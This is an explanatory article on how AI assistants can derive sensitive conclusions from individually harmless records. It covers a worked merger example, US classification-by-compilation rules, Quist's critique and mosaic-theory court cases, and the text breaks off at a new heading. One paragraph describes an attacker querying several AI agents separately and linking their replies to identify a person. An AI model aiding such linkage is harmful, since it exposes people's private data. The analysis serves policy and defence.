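# When an AI's Summaries Become More Sensitive Than Its Inputs

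## What does it mean for a summary to be more sensitive than its sources?

A collection of items can be more sensitive than any item in it, an effect called aggregation. "Sensitive" here means that the information would do damage if the wrong person read it. US officials were already writing rules about aggregation in the 1950s, when the question was whether a report containing only open facts could itself be secret. AI assistants have brought the same problem into ordinary offices because they read many documents at a time and write conclusions, some of which appear in none of the documents. A derived conclusion is one that no single source contains or supports alone, but that several sources support together. A source is any document, record or tool result that the system reads before it writes.

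### The merger example

The merger example is a constructed case that quantifies the effect. An employee asks the company's AI assistant why the large meeting rooms are full next week. The assistant searches records open to all staff and finds four that look relevant. Travel bookings show executives flying repeatedly to the city where a competitor has its head office. Room reservations set aside two days for outside guests. A law firm has sent an invoice. A notice to executives suspends their trading in the company's shares. The assistant answers that the company is planning a merger.

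None of the four records mentions a merger, and the company was willing to let any employee read each of them. The answer is more sensitive because news of a merger moves share prices, and a leak can wreck the deal.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each record should shift a reader's belief. It is easiest to apply with odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. Suppose that before seeing any record a reader puts the probability of a merger at 2%. The odds are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Each record has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the record is to turn up if the company is planning a merger than if it is not. The invoice has a ratio of 6. That would fit a world in which 30% of companies planning a merger have such an invoice on file, against 5% of the rest. To update, the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio:

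new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a merger from this record alone | Probability after this record and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel bookings | 5 | 9% | 9% |
| Room reservations | 4 | 8% | 29% |
| Law firm's invoice | 6 | 11% | 71% |
| Freeze on share trading | 3 | 6% | 88% |

The invoice, the strongest record, raises the probability to only about 11% on its own (odds of 6 to 49). The four ratios multiply to 360, which makes the odds 360 to 49 and the probability about 88%. Traders would hesitate to bet on 11%, but many would bet on 88%.

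Multiplying the ratios assumes that the records are independent given the truth, meaning that for a reader who already knew whether the company was planning a merger, one record would give no further hint about the others. Office records often break this assumption. People who fly in to meet executives need a room whether or not a merger is planned, so the room reservations partly repeat the information in the travel bookings. If the ratio for the reservations is only 1.2 once the reader has seen the travel bookings, the product falls from 360 to 108 and the probability from 88% to 69%. An assistant that counts overlapping records as separate evidence will be overconfident.

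The conclusion may also be false. Even at 88% probability, about one such conclusion in eight is wrong, and the company may only be settling a lawsuit. A false conclusion can still do harm, because a trader who believes it will act on it. The assistant in the example makes this worse by stating the conclusion without a probability, so the reader cannot see how much of it is inference.

### How the records reach the assistant

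An assistant of this kind is a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it) combined with search software. The model writes from what it learned in training and from its context, the block of text it receives for a given answer. The search software selects what goes into the context.

In a typical design, the software first cuts the company's records into passages and indexes them. Often it turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages that have similar meanings. When an employee asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the closest passages. It drops any that the employee isn't allowed to open and copies the rest into the context next to the question. The model then generates the answer piece by piece, and everything in the context can influence each piece. Many current assistants also work as agents,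 meaning the model can read the first results, write a new search and repeat the process. Searches that begin with a question about meeting rooms can lead to the guests, then the flights, and then the invoice.

The permission check in this sequence concerns one record at a time, and it is over before the conclusion exists.

The model also brings auxiliary knowledge, which is anything a reader already knows or can look up and combine with the record. The invoice has a ratio of 6 for a reader who knows that the law firm specialises in mergers, but for anyone else it is an ordinary legal bill with a ratio close to 1. How sensitive a record is therefore depends on who reads it. Arvin Quist, in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a study of US secrecy practice, tells officials to assume that the recipient is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all the related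 public information. This overstates what most human readers know, but it fairly describes a broadly trained AI model with a search index.

### Four ways a collection gains sensitivity

In the merger example, each record supplies a fragment, and the damage comes mainly from linking them. Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin of the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear agency, which warned that harmless technical data could reveal a secret once someone tied the data to a particular programme. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes the same mechanism in AI systems. An attacker questions several AI agents separately. One supplies a table matching customer numbers to names, another a log of purchases, and a third some insurance claims. Each reply looks harmless, but a shared customer number would be enough to link the claims to a named person.

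Clues can be combined even if they don't share a number. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes someone who posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and says it is their first paper. In another post, the same person praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city it was posted from. The conference publishes its list of accepted papers. Few people on that list, perhaps only one, will be first-time authors at a university in that city.

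Quantity works differently, because the items can all be of the same kind. In the 1959 bulletin's example, one production or shipping record shows a trivial amount of material, but enough of them show the total output of a weapons programme. Quist also cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. The status of a list of 23 or 499 is unclear, because there is no natural cutoff. Quist makes the same complaint about guidance that classified any "substantially complete" inventory of secure communications equipment, since one official might read that as 75% and another as 99%.

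Expert selection or judgement can also add to a collection. Quist separates lists that a clerk could compile, such as a directory of residents or a table of road distances, from works whose compiler had to know the subject. The second group includes technical handbooks, whose compilers choose the reliable figures and leave out the rest, and review articles, which add an opinion on the evidence. Quist argues that a list with nothing added should stay unclassified, but accepts that what an expert adds may be secret. An AI assistant that picks four records out of thousands and states what they have in common has done more than a clerk would, so Quist's argument against classifying mere lists does not cover the conclusion it derives.

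Saved effort is the most doubtful of the four. A collection may contain nothing that a rival could not have found, and still save them months of work. Quist considers whether that alone could justify secrecy, and notes that officials of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used 15 person-years as a guideline for substantial effort when deciding what to declassify. Quist rejects the idea for compilations that need only labour and no expertise, partly because US copyright and trade secret law mostly don't protect such labour either. AI weakens the argument further where the sources are public, since a rival with their own assistant can repeat the work with little effort. In the merger example, only staff can open the sources, so an outsider who obtains the assistant's answer avoids both the search and the problem of getting into the company's systems.

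Combining data can lower its sensitivity. The average salary of 10,000 employees is less sensitive than the 10,000 payslips behind it, because it reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Statistical agencies rely on pooling because it hides facts about individuals, but it also exposes facts about totals, which worried the Atomic Energy Commission. Pooling also protects individuals less than it appears to. If a team's total pay is $800,000 in May and $890,000 in June, and the only change is one new recruit, the two totals reveal the recruit's salary.

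### Classified, controlled and open information

The US government classifies information by the damage its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause to national security. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) uses "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs this protection. Only an original classification authority may make it, which means the President, the Vice President, or an official with written authority. Derivative classification is restating or summarising classified material in a new document and carrying the markings over. People who do this need no special authority, because they are applying someone else's decision.

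A conclusion derived from unclassified sources fits badly into this scheme because it is a new statement with no source marking to carry over, and no authorised official has looked at it. The Pentagon is meanwhile bringing AI into the classification process. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October memo that orders a small trial of an Air Force system within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions. The article also raises the risk of aggregation, since faster declassification could give an adversary more pieces from which to work out what is still secret.

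Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, sits below the classified levels. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines it as government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, gives Social Security numbers and weaknesses in critical infrastructure as examples, and quotes an industry source as saying that many contractors do not know exactly what counts as CUI. If people struggle to recognise CUI in a single document, they will find it harder to recognise in a summary of forty documents.

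### Protecting the whole or withholding a piece

Classification by compilation is one of two policies that officials have based on aggregation. Under it, an agency may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new that warrants classification. The individual items remain unclassified.

The mosaic theory supports a refusal to release a single item. An official withholds something harmless because an adversary could combine it with other things. Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) traces the idea to intelligence work, where items of little or no use alone become significant in combination. As a statement of fact that is uncontroversial, Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, remarks, but it usually appears as an argument. The argument has no obvious stopping point, since almost any fact could be a piece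 of some mosaic, and Pozen considered it especially prone to abuse, as WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reported. (Some judges use the same phrase for a rule about police surveillance, and investors use it for a way of researching shares. Those are separate subjects.)

In the merger example, a company that followed the compilation approach would leave all four records open and control the assistant's answer. The assistant might decline to write the sentence, or show it only to the people working on the deal. A company that followed the mosaic approach would remove a record from general view before any person or machine could fetch it. Removing any one record would still leave a merger more likely than not. The probability would be 55% without the invoice and 71% without the trading freeze. The company would have to remove two records to bring it below 40%.

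Compilation is a reason to control an AI system's outputs, for example by checking each answer before it reaches the user or marking it to limit who may see it. The mosaic theory supports controlling what an assistant may retrieve and what an organisation publishes.

An output check lets the reviewer judge an actual sentence, because the conclusion already exists. But the pieces remain available, and anyone else who can reach them can combine them again, with a different assistant or none, which is Quist's objection to classifying compilations at all. Controls on inputs and releases address this because they apply to every reader. However, somebody has to guess beforehand which harmless record will turn out to matter, and the clerk who needs the invoice to pay the law firm loses access to it too.

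## Can unclassified facts add up to a classified document?

Under US rules, they can. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, issued by the Obama administration in 2009 and still in force, allows an agency to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the items do not already reveal individually. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, treats the order as the source of the current rules.

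The order sets the standards elsewhere. An original classification authority must decide to classify the information. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods or infrastructure vulnerabilities. The authority must be able to identify or describe the damage they expect from disclosure. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. If the doubt is only about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

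A company merger would rarely qualify for classification, but a military equivalent might. Suppose an air base keeps four unclassified records: a large fuel order, a notice cancelling leave, a contract for interpreters of one language, and a request for vaccines against a tropical disease. An AI assistant reads them and writes that a squadron is about to deploy to a particular country. A deployment is a military plan, and an official could easily describe the damage if an enemy learned of it early. None of the four records reveals the plan by itself, so the official may classify the summary and leave the records unclassified. If the interpreters' contract had named the squadron and its destination, section 1.7(e) would not apply, because the contract alone would reveal the plan and would have been wrongly marked as unclassified.

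Section 1.7(e) does not specify how probable an inference must be before the compiled facts count as revealing it. A good guess could arguably count, even though it is uncertain, because an enemy may act on it and the damage standard requires only a reasonable expectation of damage.

*Classified National Security Information* (2010), ISOO's binding directive to agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a person without original classification authority apply existing guidance if it covers the combination of facts. If the combination reveals a new aspect that meets the criteria for classification, that person must refer it to an original classification authority. The executive order requires whoever originated the information to protect it in the meantime and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This procedure is workable if such discoveries are rare, but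 an AI assistant with a search index could make them much faster than a few authorised officials can read them.

In a March notice on AI, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that the whole order applies to AI systems. It also prohibited staff from entering classified information or CUI into any system connected to the internet or not accredited for such material. The notice does not mention compilation, and its one specific prohibition covers only inputs. If the air base's four records are neither classified nor CUI, staff may enter all of them.

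### The Defense Department's rules

The Defense Department (DoD) has more detailed rules. Its manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide*, in effect since January 2025, requires officials to decide which combinations are classified and list them in a security classification guide, the reference that staff use when they mark documents. Each entry must make clear what is classified, at what level and for how long. The manual also covers items that are already classified, which can reach a higher level when someone combines them.

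In a later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist added the complaint that an employee who must decide whether a list is "substantially complete" is making an original classification decision without authority. Requiring clear entries addresses this complaint.

Under the manual, officials should also avoid classifying a collection just because it is large, unless they can describe the damage its disclosure would cause. The collection must reveal something new. The Navy had put more weight on volume. In July 2008, the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions telling classifiers to consider compilation because of the large amount of data on Navy networks and websites, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The two policies are compatible, because a collection's size is a good reason to look for a secret but doesn't prove there is one. However,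 the Federation warned that classification by compilation is prone to misuse because it depends even more on subjective judgement than ordinary classification does.

AI appears once in the DoD manual's long list of questions for officials deciding what to classify, in a question about whether a capability is susceptible to "data aggregation from artificial intelligence". The manual gives no method for answering it. Two older questions on the list may be more useful: whether links between a project and public information cause a problem, and whether classifying the information would protect it effectively. Classification guides can themselves become sensitive through aggregation. DoD does not authorise the public release of even an unclassified guide, and may protect it as CUI, because its entries taken together may identify critical information.

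### The case against classifying compilations

Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, and wrote the first version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* in 1991 under an earlier executive order. That order covered information whose disclosure would cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information". Some officials read the phrase as permission to classify compilations, but Quist thought it covered only associations, as when an ordinary component becomes sensitive because it is linked to a secret project. Quist thought officials should never classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compiler has added nothing of substance.

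The main argument rests on the Department of Energy's keystone principle, under which officials must not divide a secret so finely that all its parts, including the context, are unclassified. Quist compares such a secret to a photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If the whole picture is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too, because otherwise anyone could collect the unclassified pieces and reassemble it. Quist concludes that if every piece is truly unclassified, the assembled picture cannot be secret.

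The logic is valid, but the keystone principle is an instruction that officials can fail to follow. Quist allows for this with the word "truly", which means that nobody has made a classification error. A compilation that reveals a secret is therefore not a counterexample, because it shows that somebody misjudged a piece. This makes the principle hard to refute, but it also means that an official can't use it to determine whether a particular set of documents is safe.

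The Atomic Energy Commission at first considered what documents could reveal together when deciding how to protect them. In 1950 it told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files of separate Secret documents if someone could combine them into an accurate estimate of Top Secret information. But by 1958 the Commission wrote in its monthly bulletin for classifiers that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified". Under that rule, if a subject was secret overall, some of the data within it had to be classified.

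The 1959 bulletin described how data can reveal a secret through association or through quantity, and it prescribed a remedy for each. If the danger was association, officials should classify whatever tied the technical data to the programme. If it was quantity, they should classify enough records that the rest could not together reveal the secret. The Commission did not consider this overclassification, because a record's level should depend both on its content and on what it reveals alongside other classified information.

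In the merger example, the remedy for quantity would be to restrict two of the four records, because any three together make a merger more likely than not, but two are not enough.

The Commission's own example of shipping records is a harder case, because a sample is enough to estimate the total. An analyst who knows there were 500 shipments and has 20 typical records averaging 3 kilograms can estimate the total at 1,500 kilograms. To prevent that, the Commission would have to classify nearly all the records or hide the number of shipments.

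Quist also argues that classifying a compilation is pointless if an adversary can make the same one from unclassified items obtained without spying. The government pays the costs of classification and gets no protection. When officials stamp "Secret" on information that obviously cannot be kept from anyone, people also take the stamp less seriously where it matters. Quist cites the Coolidge Committee, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense and four retired senior officers who reviewed classification at the Defense Department in 1956. The committee gave the classification of compilations as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible".

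This argument is persuasive for public sources but weaker for the large amount of unclassified material that has never been released, such as the merger records, which no outsider could open. Case law that Quist cites also concerns public information. In *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), an appeals court approved jury instructions saying that information does not relate to national defence if the public can lawfully get it and the government has made no effort to guard it.

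The government can classify only what it owns, produces or controls, but any one of these is enough. Quist tries to close the gap by arguing that the government doesn't control unclassified papers closely enough, because they are kept outside secure storage. But a record that a government office wrote meets the requirement wherever the office keeps it.

### Does zero damage added many times stay zero?

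Quist's most mathematical argument puts damage on a numerical scale. Disclosing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, while a Secret item might do 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. An unclassified item does no damage, because officials would otherwise have classified it. Any number of zeros adds up to zero, so a compilation of unclassified items can do no damage either.

The merger example is a counterexample to the argument. Suppose traders act only if they think a merger is more likely than not. Any one or two of the four records then cause no damage, but any three cause as much as all four. The damage from the collection is therefore not the sum of the damage from each record.

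Evidence adds up when it is measured by the logarithms of likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratios of 5, 4, 6 and 3 have base-10 logarithms of 0.70, 0.60, 0.78 and 0.48, which sum to 2.56, the logarithm of 360. None of the four logarithms is zero, as the argument would require. An official who calls a record unclassified judges that disclosing it alone would do no damage that matters, but the record can still contain evidence.

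Even that zero would not be enough. Suppose the code for a door is 58. Someone picks a random number from 00 to 99, say 71, and writes it on one sheet. On another sheet they write 29, the last two digits of the sum of 58 and 71. A person who finds only one sheet learns nothing about the code, since all 100 possibilities remain equally likely. A person with both can subtract 71 from 29, add 100 because the result is negative, and get 58.

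Adding scores also conflicts with the 1959 bulletin, which Quist quotes with approval. A shipping record that shows a trivial amount of material would score zero on Quist's scale, yet the Commission wanted many such records classified for what they revealed together. Such a record can score above zero only if officials count the damage it does in combination with others, but then the argument no longer shows that compilations are harmless.

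Quist concedes in a footnote that unclassified items could add up to a classified document if officials had to weigh risks against benefits, because the risks of many items can accumulate while their benefits overlap. Ten reports might each carry a small risk worth taking to inform engineers. If all ten tell the engineers the same thing, releasing all of them carries much more risk than releasing one and adds little benefit.

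The same scale gives awkward results for documents that are already classified. If damage adds up, 100 different Confidential items do as much damage as one Secret item, so a file containing all 100 should be classified Secret. Quist finds this sound in theory but recommends against adopting it. An employee cleared only for Confidential information could properly receive one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then hold information above their clearance.

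### Protecting the key item from the start

The keystone principle still holds even though the arithmetic fails. The door code is safe if its owner locks up either sheet. Quist's best reply to anyone who produces a compilation that reveals a secret is that the guidance is at fault, because its writers did not work out everything an expert could infer from each item together with what was already public. They should correct the guidance and classify the item that gives the secret away. Quist's example is a list of the unclassified titles of classified research projects. If the list reveals a secret trend in military research, the titles should have been classified, since otherwise an adversary could collect them one at a time.

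In practice, the two sides disagree less about the compilation than they seem to. Quist accepts that a document that reveals a secret is classified. Under section 1.7(e), an official would restrict only the document, while under Quist's rule the official would also restrict at least one source. Quist presents the rule as a restraint on secrecy, and it does keep mere lists unclassified. But when a compilation reveals a secret, the rule classifies more information than the executive order does.

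Quist suspects that the Defense Department needs the compilation theory because its staff mark each paragraph of a document separately, which makes it easy to overlook what one paragraph reveals about another. When somebody later notices the connection, they have to appeal to compilation to correct the marking. The Department of Energy does not mark its nuclear secrets by paragraph, partly because the classification of a paragraph depends on those around it. Quist admits that this explanation is oversimplified. Software that labels each record separately has the same weakness, since it doesn't consider what else a reader will see beside that record.

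Protecting the key item works only if somebody recognises it in time. In the air base example, the contract for interpreters looks like a good candidate. But an official reviewing contracts may not know about the vaccines, and next month the revealing item could be a request for maps. Correcting the guidance does not make an item secret again once it is public. Even for information that an agency has formally declassified and released, the Obama administration's order permits reclassification only if, among other conditions, the agency can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it. Quist's remedy is easiest to apply when a few obvious items reveal the secret and all of them are still under the organisation's control. An organisation with thousands of ordinary records, any three of which might combine to reveal a secret, would also need a control on the summary.

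### Does an AI summary add anything of substance?

Quist's rule covers only compilations with no "substantive value added". When the compiler has contributed expert selection, criticism or new information, officials should classify the result if that addition is secret in itself, becomes secret next to the existing items, or makes the existing items secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, had similar guidance. It generally treated compilations of unclassified information as unclassified, but allowed that the fact that a collection was complete, or that it represented an official evaluation, might be classified. Quist also finds a parallel in trade secret law, where a combination of publicly known processes can be a protected secret if the combination is unique and gives a competitive advantage.

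As in the merger example, an AI assistant that selects four records out of thousands does more than a clerk would. The sentence announcing the deployment looks like an even clearer addition, because it appears in no source and is secret in itself.

Yet Quist does not always treat a deduction as an addition. In one court case, the Army argued that the combat potential revealed by a table of unit ratings was an "added factor". Quist replies in a footnote that it was not an addition, because a reader could deduce it from the ratings. A reader could also deduce the deployment from the records, at least as a strong probability. Quist tells officials to assume an expert reader, and for that reader the assistant's sentence adds nothing to its sources.

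An AI summary is therefore an addition compared with the text of its sources, but a deduction compared with what an ideal reader would infer from them. The summary is secret either way, but the distinction affects how the sources should be classified. They can stay open if the assistant added the secret, but at least one of them is misclassified if the secret could be deduced from them. Comparison with the text is the better guide to who may see a summary, because actual readers are not ideal and most will learn something new from it. Comparison with the ideal reader is better for deciding what to publish, and it becomes a stricter test as more people have AI assistants that can make the deduction.

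### Compilation as saved labour

Quist would not classify a compilation just because it took a lot of work to make. Officials do sometimes classify scientific data that a competent rival could obtain by well-known methods, because one purpose of secrecy is to make adversaries spend resources they could otherwise use to do harm. Quist distinguishes the two cases because even routine measurements take expertise, whereas a clerk could make the compilations in question.

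AI makes combining records easier, so such a compilation is even less worth protecting when its sources are public. But AI also undermines Quist's assumption that many unclassified records are harmless partly because nobody would go to the trouble of combining them. An official in 1991 could reasonably ignore a secret that would emerge only after a year of reading fuel orders and leave notices. If AI can do that reading quickly, the same unchanged records can do damage. That strengthens the case for protecting some of the source records, or for controlling summaries of sources that outsiders can't reach. An agency that judged its records one by one before AI assistants existed has reason to review them again.

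### What the courts did with lists

Four early disputes reached the courts under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. In Quist's account, the government lost the first. For several years the Defense Department had issued unclassified indexes to its Technical Abstract Bulletins. The indexes listed the titles of research reports, and the titles were unclassified even when the reports were classified. The department then began to classify the indexes because it believed they revealed the direction of military research. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a district court ordered it to release all the unclassified entries. That covered every title, so the department released the whole document. The court never decided whether the compilation had been properly classified.

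*Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) had the opposite result. The requester sought the number and exact titles of two series of policy memoranda issued since January 20, 1969, then narrowed the request to the unclassified titles. The Council still refused. Its staff secretary swore that the titles together would help a foreign analyst identify the issues that most worried the United States and see how the government reacted to world events. The court accepted that the entire list was reasonably classified, but left open a future claim to a document listing the unclassified titles in "scrambled" sequence and edited form. Quist concludes that the dates and chronological order were substantive additions, which makes the decision fit the rule. But they were very small additions, because anyone could sort a list by date. An AI assistant will do it when asked for a timeline, and no one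 would regard the result as expert work.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter requested the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units in four resource areas. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The Army argued that the regulation meant only the raw data, and that the full set was classified as a compilation in any case. The district court ordered the ratings released, reasoning that different people could defeat the compilation rule by each asking for one unit's ratings. The Army swore that it would have noticed such a scheme very early, but this did not persuade the judge.

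The appeals court reversed the decision. It deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation, relying on three generals who swore that the Army had always considered the information classified, and it accepted that the compilation was more sensitive than its parts. Quist thinks the generals' statements mattered more than the compilation argument. The Army's conduct also supports Quist's general position. Immediately after first refusing the reporter, the Army changed the regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, evidently because it had seen the same gap as the district judge.

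The Technical Abstract Bulletins came back to court in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987). A district court had ruled for the department without a trial. The appeals court accepted the compilation theory, which it described as classification in context, but set the ruling aside because it wanted more facts. One question was whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue available in public libraries. If they did, an adversary could have used the catalogue to reconstruct much of the secret list.

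By the time the case returned to the district court, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of their information. The requesters argued that the department could evidently separate the sensitive parts from the rest, and asked for the old bulletins with the same omissions. The district court refused. It filed no written opinion, so Quist learned of the refusal from the requesters' lawyer.

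## When have courts accepted the mosaic argument?

In a mosaic claim, the government withholds an item that is harmless alone but could reveal a secret when combined with information held elsewhere. This makes the claim harder to check than those in the disputes over lists, such as the Army's table of readiness ratings, where the requested collection itself revealed the secret. American judges have mostly accepted mosaic claims from intelligence agencies. Since 2010, some have also accepted a version from criminal defendants, who argued that the police had assembled too complete a picture of their lives.

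### From a spy's book to the Freedom of Information Act

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the CIA relied on a secrecy agreement to seek review of a manuscript that Victor Marchetti, a former employee, planned to write about the agency. The appeals court allowed this for classified information that was not already public. It reasoned that an item can look trivial to an outsider but matter greatly to someone who knows the context, and that judges know too little about foreign intelligence to review classification decisions well. The publisher later printed the book with blank spaces where the CIA had deleted passages.

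The image of a mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their overseas messages. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had intercepted anything. The appeals court accepted that even the existence of any interception was a state secret, and compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic".

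Yes-or-no answers can reveal more together than any one of them seems to reveal alone. Suppose 20 plaintiffs each get an answer, and the 12 who hear "yes" all used the same cable company. A foreign government would then know which company to avoid. But the ruling left the plaintiffs in the case unable to prove that anyone had read their messages.

The Supreme Court adopted the mosaic argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had taken part in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. There were at least 185 researchers and 80 institutions. The CIA withheld the researchers' names and those of 21 institutions that had not agreed to disclosure. A law made the CIA's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and the Court read it broadly enough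 to cover the researchers. The Court also let the CIA withhold the institutions' names, because an observer could use them to identify the researchers.

This is a relatively strong mosaic claim because the Court could say what the secret was (a researcher's identity), which item led to it (the name of a university) and roughly how (few people at that university did such work).

Later claims were often looser. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) recounts that in October 2001 the Attorney General reversed the Justice Department's presumption in favour of disclosure under FOIA. The government then invoked the mosaic theory more often, according to Just Security. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups asked for the names of people detained in the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The appeals court refused by two votes to one. The majority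 believed that a complete list would show terrorist groups how the investigation was going, including which of their members the government had missed. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, accused the majority of uncritical deference. The detainees were free to identify themselves, so a terrorist group could already find out which of its members were being held, but only one person at a time.

Two other appeals courts disagreed about whether the government could close deportation hearings to the press after the attacks. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), the court accepted that details from open hearings might help terrorists. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the court took the danger seriously but still rejected blanket closure, partly because it thought the government could use the same argument to close almost any proceeding with some connection to national security.

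### Why judges defer

Congress did not intend judges to defer this much. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges in FOIA cases could not question whether a document was properly classified. The next year Congress overrode President Ford's veto to let judges read classified documents in private and decide that question for themselves. But in their report, the legislators told courts to give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation. Public Citizen's *Margaret Kwoka’s new article on the Freedom of Information Act* describes research by Kwoka, a law professor, who found that courts routinely defer to agencies in practice.

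Courts have practical reasons to defer to agencies that make this argument. A judge sees one record, while the agency knows what else is public and what adversaries are looking for. If a judge wrongly upholds a refusal, the public can ask again later, but nobody can recall a secret once a court has released it. And an agency often can't explain in open court why an item matters without revealing what it wants to hide.

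In national security cases, judges tend to ask only whether the agency's explanation is logical or plausible. That standard is easy to meet even for an ordinary claim, and almost any mosaic claim can meet it, because it is always plausible that somebody could combine a record with other information.

### Pozen's criticism and the government's reply

David Pozen made this objection in 2005, while a law student. Pozen considered the mosaic theory valid in principle, but argued that agencies were applying it in ways nobody could falsify, that this conflicted with FOIA's purpose, and that the theory was easy to stretch and abuse. Pozen therefore argued that judges should examine mosaic claims more closely than existing precedent called for. The abstract that Free Government Information reprinted describes the article as the first detailed work on the subject.

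The merger example shows what closer examination could involve. The law firm's invoice raises the probability of a merger from 55% to 88% for a reader who has the other three records. The company can therefore name the conclusion, list the other pieces and say how much the invoice adds. It can't do this for the canteen menu, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The bare statement that "a competitor might combine this with other information" is true of any record, including the menu, so it doesn't help in choosing between records.

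The government replies that people do combine pieces of information, and that the agency can't always identify the other pieces because the requester holds some of them. The FBI tried to demonstrate this with a test called Operation Mosaic. William Webster, then the FBI's director, described the test in a 1982 article summarised in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (FindLaw). He warned that requesters could learn about sensitive FBI sources by combining innocuous records released under FOIA with records released at other times, or with what they personally knew.

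That is a reasonable answer to anyone who doubts that the mosaic theory is true. A member of a criminal gang may need only a date and a place to recognise an informant, and the FBI can't know in advance what the gang remembers. But it doesn't answer Pozen, who accepts the theory and asks why it applies to a given record. An agency can also give its reasons to the judge alone, which avoids much of the difficulty of explaining them in public.

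Litigation by Ryan Shapiro, then a doctoral student at MIT, shows how an agency's reasons can affect the outcome. Shapiro and other requesters wanted the "search slips" and processing notes that FBI staff create when they answer FOIA requests. In 2016 Judge Randolph Moss rejected an FBI policy of withholding these records almost automatically. In March 2017 he let the FBI withhold them case by case, where release could let a savvy requester assemble a mosaic of protected information, as Lawfare reported. He had by then read the redacted parts of the FBI's declarations. The FBI had to meet only a "modest burden", according to the Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017), and the judge noted that requesters had made a staggering number of requests about the investigations in question.

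The number of requests matters because search slips are most revealing in bulk. Suppose the FBI releases the slips for 50 requests and refuses them for three. If it refuses only when it has something to hide, requesters can tell from the refusals which three subjects are worth investigating. The FBI can prevent this only by sometimes refusing when it has nothing to hide, so a valid mosaic claim can require it to withhold papers that are harmless even in combination. This is the best argument for a broad rule, but it also shows how much such a rule can cover.

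Shapiro separately asked for the FBI's records about the mosaic theory and its handling of FOIA cases. In 2019 an appeals court reversed a ruling in the government's favour because the FBI had not sufficiently explained its determinations, according to the Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019).

### Can a compilation of public records be private?

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the government argued that a collection deserved protection even though its contents were public. A journalist had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI compiles these records, known as rap sheets, from arrests, charges and convictions, most of them public somewhere, that it gathers from police forces and courts across the country.

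The Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the rap sheet. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone could find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The Court said the scattered records had "practical obscurity", meaning they were public but so hard to gather that the person they described still had a privacy interest in the compiled record.

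Practical obscurity protects people by making their records expensive to search. Suppose it costs $50 to check one applicant at one courthouse, and a thorough search covers 40 courthouses. A landlord with ten applicants would have to spend $20,000 to check them all, and so won't do it. If an AI agent can search the same courts online for 50 cents a person, the landlord pays $5 and checks everyone. The applicants lose their protection even though neither the law nor any record has changed.

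Some of the obscurity remains because many court files are still on paper or behind a paywall. An AI agent may also confuse two people with the same name, which is less likely with an official record based on fingerprints. A release by the FBI would therefore add some certainty even if anyone could make a rough copy. But this protection will shrink as courts put more files online and software gets better at matching names.

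The Court also reasoned that FOIA exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that a private person's rap sheet reveals little about that. This reason doesn't depend on how hard the record is to compile, so the FBI could still withhold the rap sheet even if a court dropped the obscurity argument. But the decision wouldn't stop a private company from compiling the same record from the courts' websites, since FOIA governs only what federal agencies release.

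Courts can also treat people as still entitled to the obscurity they had before a new technology threatened it. The Supreme Court has done this in cases about police surveillance.

### Defendants turn the argument against the police

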